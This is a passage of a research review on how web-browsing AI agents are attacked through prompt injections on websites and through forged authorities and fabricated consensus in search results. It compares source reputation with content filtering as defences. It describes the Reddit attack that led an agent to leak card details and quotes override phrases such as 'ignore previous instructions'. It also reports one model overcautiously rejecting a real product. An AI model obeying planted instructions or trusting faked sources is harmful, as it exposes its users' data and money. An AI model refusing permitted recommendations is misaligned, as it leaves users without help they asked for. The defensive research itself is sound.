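Smaller units also have shorter records. Someone whose posts are 45% hostile still has a 5% chance of starting with five harmless ones, so five harmless posts are weak evidence. Over 1,000 posts, a hostile share of just 0.3% gives the same 5% chance of seeing only harmless ones. Most commenters never write nearly that many, so the best available estimate for them is probably the record of the site's comments as a whole, kept separate from the record of what the site itself publishes.

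Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether a review is true. An agent comparing rice cookers has to read the reviews, some of which may be fake, and Villa and Tan leave it to the platforms' moderators to deal with those.

### Lists of good and bad sites

Eric Lawrence, who works on SmartScreen and writes the blog text/plain, calls blocking known bad sites necessary but "wildly insufficient", because SmartScreen would probably miss a page that contains a prompt injection but is otherwise harmless. Lists of good sites also fail, because those sites carry text written by strangers.

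Lawrence's remaining option is to limit what the agent can do. A person could approve every step, or the agent could run on an isolated machine without the user's data or passwords. But then it couldn't do the kind of job that makes an agent worth having, such as booking a restaurant table, ordering flowers and emailing the user's wife a reminder.

His case against lists of good sites is stronger than his case against lists of bad ones. Pages that try to steal from agents may also try to cheat people, and an ordinary scam detector could catch those. In the other campaign that Zscaler found, a fake manual for programming software told agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The same site tried to scam human developers, so SmartScreen could in principle block it without any checks specific to agents. But it couldn't block a hostile review on a large marketplace without blocking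 the whole marketplace.

### An early attack through Reddit

In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Maryland showed how an attacker could use a well-known platform to reach agents. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* reports their tests of two commercial agents, Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn. The team invented a refrigerator, the Himmelblau Königskühl Diplomat DK-75, and built a website for it with specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for credit card details. Then they posted about it on Reddit. Nobody else had ever mentioned the refrigerator, so an agent looking for it could find their posts without the team flooding popular forums.

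The simplest posts worked best. They had no pictures and told the agent to visit the linked site, with hardly any reason given. MultiOn went offline before the team started counting, so all the counts are for Computer Use. It gave away card details and addresses in all 10 trials that started from the Reddit post, but nothing in the 10 trials where the team gave it the link to the malicious site directly.

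Two other attacks used the same route. In one, Computer Use downloaded and ran a program from a deliberately suspicious website in all 10 trials. In the other, it emailed the user's parent to ask for money or card details in all 10 trials. The counted trials began with the agent already at the malicious post, so they don't measure how often an agent would come across one.

Li and colleagues attribute the Reddit post's ten successes, compared with none for the bare link, to agents' trust in established platforms. That may be right, but the post also contained an instruction that the bare link did not. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to test the same post on an unknown site as well.

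They recommended that agents visit only approved domains and ask the user before opening a new one. Despite Lawrence's objection, this rule would probably have stopped all three attacks as the team ran them. Reddit might well be on the approved list, but the second site, where the damage happened, wouldn't be. The rule wouldn't stop an attack that stays on one site. In Villa and Tan's example, a review on a shopping site contains an instruction for the agent to reply to it with the user's card details.

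The leading models have since become much harder to fool. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic's later results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 were much better, but the tests used different attacks, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

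But many agents run on weaker models. Four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test paid for the fake licence key. Villa and Tan ran an agent on GPT-5.4 mini with no added defence, and it interacted with the malicious pop-up in 85.5% of attacks on average. They counted any such interaction as a success for the attacker, though it is much easier to achieve than stealing a card number.

### Injections on live websites

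Experiments like these use attacks that researchers wrote. To find attacks already on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of a public archive's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (domains or subdomains). They looked for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

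That is about one page in 124,000, compared with one in 1,000 in the earlier false-alarm example. At this rate, the filter in that example would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every injection it caught. This problem is much smaller for email filters, because so much email is spam.

The true number is higher, because the phrase list misses disguised wording and most languages other than English, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. The archive also has a different mix of authors from *BrowseSafe++*, where almost a third of the injections from real websites were in shared documents and forums.

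| Who wrote the injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties, in job adverts and other listings | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators wrote 81% of the injections. But an operator can put the same injection on every page by adding one line to a server's settings, so counting hosts is fairer. On 106 of the 285 hosts (37%), someone other than the operator wrote the injection, so a bad score for the domain would punish the wrong party.

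Few of the people who wrote these injections seem to have been after money. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, including some from two other search services, more than half were meant to disrupt the agent, for example by making it return random numbers. Thousands were instructions to AI systems not to reuse the site's content or attempts to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, page or person, and 13 were attempts to steal data.

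Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, after searching the same archive's monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. It found pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI answers, and a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction. The number of cases it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base.

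Andrews looked at HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. People don't normally see them, but some agents' software passes them to the model. In 217 million responses from September 2026, 7,959 sites sent a header meant for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to other files or services. Thirty sites sent injections, 22 of them as pranks.

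#### Are popular sites safer?

Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest concentration between ranks 100,000 and 1 million, so a site's popularity is some evidence in its favour. But job boards, web hosts, shops and phone companies had raised rates even in some of the higher ranks, in some cases including the top 1,000. Job boards and shops publish a lot of text written by other people, and an agent looking for a rice cooker will spend most of its time on shopping sites.

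### How much history a site has

Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains. A company whose agents visit those domains every day can quickly build long records for them. It will have much shorter records for domains ranked between 100,000 and 1 million, where injections are most concentrated. Email providers have the same difficulty with small senders.

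In one respect, websites are easier to track than spammers, who may abandon a domain within days. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for old copies of the affected pages, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. This figure overstates how long injections last, because the sample leaves out any that had disappeared before October 2025. When the researchers loaded the pages again in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the body of a page were gone. Still, a block list several months old would catch many of these pages.

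A web page can also differ from one visitor to the next, whereas an email that has arrived is a fixed text the server can examine. A website can recognise an agent and send it a different page, in which case the record from ordinary visits is poor evidence of what the agent will get. Sites already have the means to do this. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had correctly identified the archive's crawler as one.

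### Who notices an attack?

Gmail can learn from its users because they see the spam that gets through. Khodayari and colleagues estimate that 87% of the injections in their larger set were invisible to people. Even a visible attack by content may go unreported. If an agent avoids the best rice cooker because of an invented recall, its owner will probably be satisfied with the second best.

Security researchers can't easily see which attacks work either. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained hidden text meant to convince AI ad checkers that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling an ad checker in real use. It ranks injections by what they try to do, partly because it has little information about which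 ones succeed.

Agents could report attacks themselves. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 different injections. The proprietary models flagged the injection in 25% of runs and followed it in 0.6%, while the smallest models flagged it in 5% and followed it in 4%. In six runs, a model both flagged the injection and followed it. Detectors such as BrowseSafe could supply many more reports.

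A site's reputation would then depend almost entirely on content analysis, with no users to correct it. Gmail's users could restore a wrongly blocked sender by unmarking its mail as spam, even if few did. Google found that most matches from a simple search for injection phrases came from articles about prompt injection, so a careless system could give security researchers some of the worst scores on the web. Unit 42's article even opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

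### What one miss costs

A missed spam message usually wastes a few seconds, and most phishing works only if a person clicks a link or types a password. An agent can act on an injection immediately, using whatever access its user has given it. Unit 42's scale ranges from an injection that makes the agent include a recipe for flan, at the bottom, to attacks that destroy data, at the top.

The damage may also spread to other sites. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from a different site. A forum post could therefore expose a customer's bank data, even if the bank's site has a perfect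 reputation and no comments section.

Higher stakes change how suspicious a filter should be. If a miss costs $C$ and a false alarm costs $F$, blocking an input is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that it is hostile satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + C}$$

Gmail uses the same spam cut-offs for everyone, but agents with different powers need different ones. If a missed spam message costs its reader 1p worth of time and a lost genuine message costs £1, the filter should block only messages that are at least 99% likely to be spam. For an agent buying a rice cooker with a saved card, missing a hostile page might cost £500, while losing a harmless page might cost only 50p because other shops sell rice cookers. This agent should avoid any page with more than a 0.1% chance of being hostile. If the agent has no card or passwords and missing a hostile page also costs 50p, the threshold rises to 50%.

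### Who starts the contact

Email filters can detect a spammer by a sudden burst of messages. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a website sends nothing and waits for agents to visit, so there is no burst to detect.

Attackers do have to get agents to find their sites. In both campaigns that Zscaler documented, they first manipulated search engines to rank their sites higher. Obscure searches are easier to exploit because fewer sites compete for them, as with Li and colleagues' refrigerator. An agent is also least likely to already know a reliable site for these searches.

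Unlike a mail server, which can't choose who writes to it, the agent can start from a shop that the user already trusts and search more widely only if it has to. But each link it follows can lead to a source with a different record. Andrews advises treating the files and services that headers point to as new, untrusted sources.

Users can also give a site more authority than they intend. Andrews tested three Claude models with injections in headers, and the models ignored the injections by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed the injections in 7 of 9 runs. People have good reasons to make such requests, such as wanting an agent to complete a warranty claim. Email filtering differs here because mail servers don't follow instructions in the messages they sort.

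### Which parts carry over

The email approach carries over almost unchanged to text that a site's operator wrote. An agent can block domains with a bad record, recognise the real domains of well-known businesses and be wary of new domains. These checks work for the 179 hosts where Khodayari and colleagues found injections placed by the operator, provided that someone has detected the injections and the site shows every visitor the same page.

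Listings, reviews, comments and advertisements need a finer unit of reputation than the domain. That unit can be the account if a site has reliable accounts with long histories. On other sites it will have to be coarser, such as all the reviews on one marketplace.

The web has no real counterpart to email's spam button or to the warning signs in sending volume. No company has the power over websites that Google has over bulk senders, who must authenticate their mail to reach Gmail users, so agent makers can only ask site owners to cooperate. OpenAI already asks them to add descriptive tags to their pages so its browser can use those pages more reliably, and Nikolić and colleagues suggest that owners could mark untrusted regions in the same way.

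## Do language models already judge a page by its source?

An agent can favour some sources even if its maker has never given it a reputation score or a list of good sites. Its language model was trained on a lot of text about well-known shops, newspapers and journals, and this can affect which of them the agent chooses. In 2026, researchers tested this by putting different names on the same content, following agents through real searches, and planting fake pages among real search results.

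### The same item under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by having them choose between paired items with the same meaning but different source names. The news stories and paper abstracts in each pair were reworded versions of each other, and the products had identical names, prices and descriptions. If only the content mattered, the models would pick each source in about half of its comparisons.

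The spread of these win rates shows how strong a model's preferences are. If a model ranked the study's 70 shopping sites in a fixed order and always chose the higher one, the standard deviation of the win rates would be about 29 points. If it had no preferences, the standard deviation would be zero. When choosing between identical products, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a standard deviation of 20.2 points and GPT-4.1 Mini 18.3, while the two smallest models had a standard deviation of zero. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which sources were best.

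A model's stated opinion of a shop is a poor predictor of what it will buy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation was 16.6 when it was asked directly which of two shopping sites was better, but only 1.4 when it chose between products from those sites.

The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health but 19% for papers on computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were odd exceptions, such as the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranking above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

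These results don't show that the models chose badly. In the shopping task, they had to choose the more suitable product based on "overall quality and reliability", and the shop is part of that. If two shops offer the same rice cooker at the same price, a sensible buyer chooses the shop more likely to deliver it.

The models' choices between news articles are harder to defend. Khan and colleagues collected three articles about each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked the models to choose the one with the best journalistic standards. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices shifted with the names.

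Telling the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources made little difference, and sometimes it strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling a model what to look for worked better. In a separate test with real Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to choose on price. A user who cares about price is therefore better off saying so, since asking the agent to be unbiased may achieve nothing.

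Models can also fail to recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account's handle on X, @apfactcheck. Using the organisation's web address caused no such drop. Khan and colleagues found that models usually connect a source's names if the names look alike, and warn that impostors could exploit this.

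### Preferences in real searches

In a real search, each shop offers different products, so a shop that agents often choose may just have better ones. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tried to separate the effect of the source from the effect of what it offers. They gave 12 agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. The agents searched the live web and received up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. They could select any number of results but couldn't open the pages.

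The researchers first matched results by which of the user's requirements they met. Suppose the user wants a rice cooker under £80 with a brown rice setting. If Amazon's and Walmart's results both show a suitable price but don't mention brown rice, they form a matched pair. The researchers removed the web addresses and source names, then used another language model to decide which requirements each result met. Its decisions agreed with those of human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

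Models also often favour items in certain places on a list, so the researchers showed a list of ten results ten times, each time moving every item along one place and the last item to the front. They could then compare, for example, how often the agent chose Amazon's item and Walmart's item when each was third.

A source could still look good only because it met weak rivals. To correct for this, Song and colleagues used a statistical model, similar to those that rank chess players, to give each source a rating $\beta$, with 0 for an average source. They turned the rating into a preference score:

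$$\tau = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1+\nu e^{\beta/2}}$$

Here $\nu$ sets how often a comparison ends in a tie, meaning the agent chooses both items or neither. For example, with $\beta = 0.6$ and $\nu = 2$, the agent chooses only this source's item in 33% of comparisons and only the average source's item in 18%. The remaining 49% are ties, and the score is 15 percentage points.

Every agent preferred some sources and avoided others in all three kinds of search. The table shows the lowest and highest scores that the 12 models gave some common sources.

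| Source | Type of search | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| Target | Products | 0 | +12 |
| Reddit | Products | −37 | −13 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| ACL Anthology | Papers | +16 | +47 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 | −5 |

The models favored some businesses over others of the same kind. All 12 had a statistically clear preference for Walmart, but only two had one for Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half of the models avoided Expedia. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

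#### When a worse item wins

Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met every requirement the other did, plus one more. They counted only the cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median result. When the sources were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. When the agent showed no clear preference for or against either source, it chose the worse item 19% of the time.

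The 68% figure probably overstates the harm to users. Among the 20 most common sources in the product searches, most models avoided six: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. None of these is mainly a shop. A Reddit post can describe exactly the right rice cooker without offering one for sale, and the matching didn't account for whether a page sold the product. An agent that instead chooses a shop's page with one detail missing may be doing what the user wants. The gap between Booking.com and Expedia is better evidence of a bias, since both sites take hotel bookings.

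Being an avoided source also seemed to matter more than being a preferred one. In all three kinds of search, most models chose a neutral source's worse item over an avoided source's better one more often than they chose a preferred source's worse item over a neutral source's better one.

#### How much the name itself matters

To check whether the models preferred some sources only because their descriptions were better written, Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and source names from 11 of the models and then restored them. On average, restoring them raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

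They also swapped the web addresses within matched pairs, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. In the product searches, the models chose an item more often when it had a preferred source's address. The difference ranged from 19 percentage points (GPT-5.4-nano) to 65 (Llama 4 Maverick). At 65 points, Llama 4 Maverick chose the item with the preferred address about 82% of the time. The differences were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24), and three of the hotel results were too uncertain to rule out chance.

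So the name affects the choice directly. But these agents had only a title, an extract and an address, and the address counts for more when there is so little other information. An agent that opens the pages and reads the full specifications might rely less on the address.

#### Why it happens and what reduces it

The agents sometimes used the name to fill in missing facts. In one example, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The agent chose Walmart's because it guessed, reasonably, that Walmart would be cheap.

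Song and colleagues tried three remedies on pairs of items, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. They added the same suitable price to both descriptions, told the model that the web address had nothing to do with the price, or told it that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's item without a remedy and with each one.

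| Model | No remedy | Same price added | Address called irrelevant | Avoided shop called cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling the models that the address was irrelevant had almost no effect, much like the instruction to ignore news sources in Khan and colleagues' test. Adding the price helped all five models, though only slightly in three of them. An agent could find the price itself by opening both pages before it chooses. Telling the model that the avoided shop is cheap worked more consistently, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

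The preferences may come from training, which also offers a more thorough remedy. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products. The training always rewarded choosing the product that met more requirements. When one shop's name was on the better product 80% of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of pairs in which both products were equally good. With an even split in training, they chose it about half the time. An even split also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

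The models had in effect learned a reputation score from the shop's record. When the descriptions don't show which product is better, it makes sense to favour a shop that has had the better one four times out of five. But here the shop's record affected the choice even though the products were equally good.

### Fake authorities and fake agreement

Preferring trustworthy sources can protect an agent only if it recognises them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and credited each table to an invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Since the sources were invented, the models were reacting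 to the type of source the name suggested.

According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), language models changed their answers much more when a suggestion supposedly came from human experts than when the same suggestion came from friends or other models. This happened whether the suggestion was right or wrong. An attacker can therefore benefit from inventing an expert or an institution.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how well such inventions work in search results. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question they invented a product or service for the attacker to promote, such as a diabetes supplement called GlucoBalance Pro. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 308 cases per model.

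In each attack, the researchers replaced the first Google result, or the first three, with pages they had written. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. The table gives the average success rate across the models.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Invisible text that tells the agent to recommend the product | 0.3% |
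| Misleading extract | A search summary that praises the product, above a page that never mentions it | 1.2% |
| Hidden claim | Invisible text that describes a made-up study | 2.4% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% |
| Fabricated consensus | Three pages of different types that agree without citing each other | 24.8% |
| Authority plus citation chain | A page from a fake authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

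The models almost never followed the hidden instruction, which is a prompt injection. The last three attacks worked far more often. They give no instructions, and instead use content that exploits the ways an agent might judge a source. Detectors such as BrowseSafe would detect little on these pages.

Success rates across all six attacks varied widely by model, from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the attack fabricated a consensus, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product in 73% of cases. Cost and size may partly explain the difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than Sonnet, recommended the product in 12.5% of all attacks. But the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro still did so in 21.2%.

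The most resistant models seem to have avoided being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mostly on what it already knew. Relying on prior knowledge works for established products but would be less useful for a recent recall.

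#### Three voices or one voice three times

Chen and colleagues tested how the number of planted pages affected Gemini 3 Flash. The fabricated consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. The citation chain also worked better with more pages, but showing the same forged authority two or three times was no more effective than showing it once.

One person can create all three pages of a consensus, which is a small Sybil attack. A shopping agent that sees an institute, a news site and a forum all praise the same rice cooker has to find out whether the three are independent. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a version that needs only one fake page, which carries its own ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback.

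The position of the three pages in the results had no statistically significant effect. The consensus attack succeeded in 77% of cases with the pages at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With about 44 questions per position, though, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

Repetition may matter more for other models. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, repeating a claim from less credible sources could outweigh a more credible source that contradicted it. They used older models that had to choose between two answers, whereas Chen and colleagues repeated a forged authority among ordinary search results. The two findings are compatible, but it isn't safe to assume that copies are harmless to an agent. Schuster and colleagues also retrained models in a way that removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition while keeping most of the models'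 original source preferences.

#### Damage that the success rate leaves out

An attack can fail to win a recommendation and still influence the answer. For example, an agent might mention the leaky rice cooker as a promising option without recommending it. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's claim, then subtracted the score of the same model's answer to the clean results. Of the citation-chain attacks that failed, 15% still raised the score by at least 0.3 over the clean results.

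Asking a model to check its own answer may not reveal a successful attack. When attacks in consumer technology succeeded, the models that wrote the answers gave them an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model that didn't know about the attack gave them 0.30.

The researchers also tried a defensive prompt on three models. It ranked types of evidence, asked for two or three independent sources for each claim, and warned that any web page might be hostile, but it didn't identify any particular source as unreliable. The attack's success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. The prompt didn't help Gemini 3 Flash against the citation chain, where the attacker had written three sources and could easily appear to meet the request for independent ones.

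The software around the model also affects how often forged authority succeeds. When Chen and colleagues ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the success rate rose from 27% to 59% for Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 23% to 11% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

### Accepting fakes and rejecting the real thing

Agents can install add-ons, often called skills, that let them do new tasks. A bad recommendation is more dangerous here because a malicious skill can act with the agent's access. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend OpenClaw skills for ten high-stakes jobs, such as payroll and trading.

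With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer all ten times. Claude never did, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its skills, although OpenClaw is real. When three planted pages recommended a skill that didn't exist, Claude rejected it all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it all ten times and gave the exact command to install it. In a further test of the consensus attack on skills for OpenClaw and two other systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 fake skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

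Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. It stopped rejecting OpenClaw when four of the jobs were replaced with harmless versions, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. It also didn't reject real products in small tests with another agent system and with ordinary developer tools.

These results make Claude's 0.0% in the main test harder to interpret. The attacker promoted only invented products there, which no model could have heard of. A model that refused to recommend any unfamiliar brand would get a perfect score, but it would also never recommend a good new one. To show whether Claude does this, the test would need some genuine new products with honest reviews. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, resisted nearly all the fake supplements and software but accepted nearly all the fake skills, perhaps because it knew much less about skills and had to rely on the search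 results.

### A reputation system that nobody manages

These preferences work like a partly sensible reputation system. Song and colleagues compared the preference scores of the 20 most common sources with how well those sources' items met users' requests. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers, so models tend to prefer sources that usually have what the user wants. The preference for medical journals on medical questions also makes sense.

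But nobody keeps a record of why a model prefers a source. Gmail could look up a domain's score, see which messages had lowered it and change it when users complained. A model's preference for Walmart is spread across its parameters, with no list of past orders to check. If a good shop starts cheating its customers, the model may go on favouring that shop until the developer retrains the model. The shop's rivals can't appeal, and the user probably doesn't know that the preference exists. Switching to another model can also change the preferences immediately. For example, GPT-5.4-nano avoids eBay, while GPT-5.6 Luna prefers it.

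Little-known sources lose out, as newcomers do in other reputation systems. In Song and colleagues' product searches, the median model chose a preferred source's worse item over a neutral source's better one about 35% of the time, compared with about 20% when both sources were neutral. The neutral group includes most of the smaller shops that appeared often enough to rate. The very smallest appeared too rarely, so the study can't show how they fare. Song and colleagues warn that the preferences could grow stronger if developers train new models on agents' past choices. A small shop that agents rarely choose would then have few chances to improve its record.

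The system is also open to impersonation. A mail server checks a signature before it looks up a sender's reputation, but a model may react to any name it reads. Software can give the model the page's real web address and ignore the source name given on the page. This should reduce the risk, since the address had most of the effect in Song and colleagues' tests. It doesn't stop lookalike domains, or a dishonest seller who opens an account on a marketplace the model already prefers.

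SearchGEO doesn't measure how much an attacker could gain in this way. Its attacker had no control over real high-authority domains, such as government sites, universities and Wikipedia, and the researchers barred their fake pages from impersonating real institutions. The 14.2% success rate for forged authority therefore comes from institutions and experts unfamiliar to the models. An attacker who gets the same text onto a site that models already favour may well do better.

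## Which works better when the two are tested side by side?

Three studies compared judging by source with judging by content, one with email, one with people and one with language models. Judging by source did well in all three, but the alternatives it was compared with differed a lot between studies.

### Judging email without reading it

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, tested how much spam a mail server could catch without reading any of it. Their system, SNARE, uses 13 features. Five are available as soon as the sender's machine makes contact: its network (such as a particular internet provider), its distance from the recipient, how tightly other mail-sending machines cluster around its address, how common spam is at that hour, and whether it accepts the connections that a real mail server would. The number of recipients is available once the server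 has the message's header, and the length once it has the whole message. The other six features are the average and variation of distance, length and number of recipients over the previous 24 hours.

Only those six depend on the sender's own past. Most of the others use the sender's surroundings, so they can be applied to an unknown sender. This worked in 2007 because most spam came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. About 90% of legitimate messages travelled 2,500 miles or less, compared with 28% of spam, and 20 networks hosted 42% of the spamming addresses.

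The researchers used two weeks of logs from the security company McAfee. They set SNARE to catch 70% of spam, about as much as the blacklists of the time, and measured how much legitimate mail it wrongly flagged.

| What SNARE used | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| The sender's network only | 0.76% |
| All five features from first contact | 0.44% |
| Those, plus message length and number of recipients | 0.29% |
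| All 13 features, with 24 hours of history | 0.20% |
| All 13, but exempting the 50 networks with the most false alarms | 0.14% |
| All 13, for senders absent from the training data | 5.2% |

A sender's history helped, but SNARE would have flagged about one in 19 legitimate messages from new senders, 26 times its overall false positive rate. The exemption also had a drawback, because about 11% of spam came from the 50 exempt networks.

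The threshold also matters. In *SNARE*, an earlier report, Syed, Feamster and colleagues caught about 93% of spam using a single packet of data, but they also wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine emails, or one in 14, which few people would accept.

Even at its best, SNARE left a lot of spam for a content filter to catch. Out of 100,000 messages, 95% of them spam, it would stop 66,500 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones. Of the remaining 33,490, 85% would be spam. Hao and colleagues therefore proposed SNARE as a first pass. The server would sort messages into two queues and first process the one with messages more likely to be legitimate. Messages in the other queue would go through slower filters, including content filters, before the server dropped any. Those filters' verdicts would then help retrain SNARE.

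The study compared SNARE with blacklists, which also judge senders, but didn't test a content filter. It couldn't have tested one fairly, because the researchers treated McAfee's scores as the correct answers, and those scores were based partly on message content. The results show that a server can remove most spam from known senders with little processing and very few mistakes. However, spammers hadn't yet had any reason to adapt to SNARE. Hao and colleagues thought that spammers could evade each feature to some extent, for example by varying message length, but that evading all of them would be difficult, particularly without making the botnet somewhat less effective.

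### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people judge live websites: 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford first-year students. Participants could search the web as they normally would and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to five minutes each for two articles about bullying. One was on the site of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was on the site of the American College of Pediatricians, a group with an estimated 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians couldn't decide, and 60% of the students chose the College.

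Another task used a minimumwage.com article that argued higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
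|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score for judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The fact-checkers spent about half a minute on each unfamiliar page before they left to find out who was behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs across the top of the browser instead of reading down the page. Most historians and students stayed longer and looked for signs of quality on the page itself. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College's list of references. One student took the ".org" in the College's web address as a sign that a government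 agency might have subsidised it.

The fact-checkers did read the content, but they interpreted it differently once they knew the source. One spent eight seconds on the College's page, looked the group up, and came back after a minute and twenty seconds. The fact-checker then took a seemingly harmless statement in the article's summary, that "no group should be singled out", as an argument against programmes that protect gay students in particular, and said that the article alone would never have revealed this.

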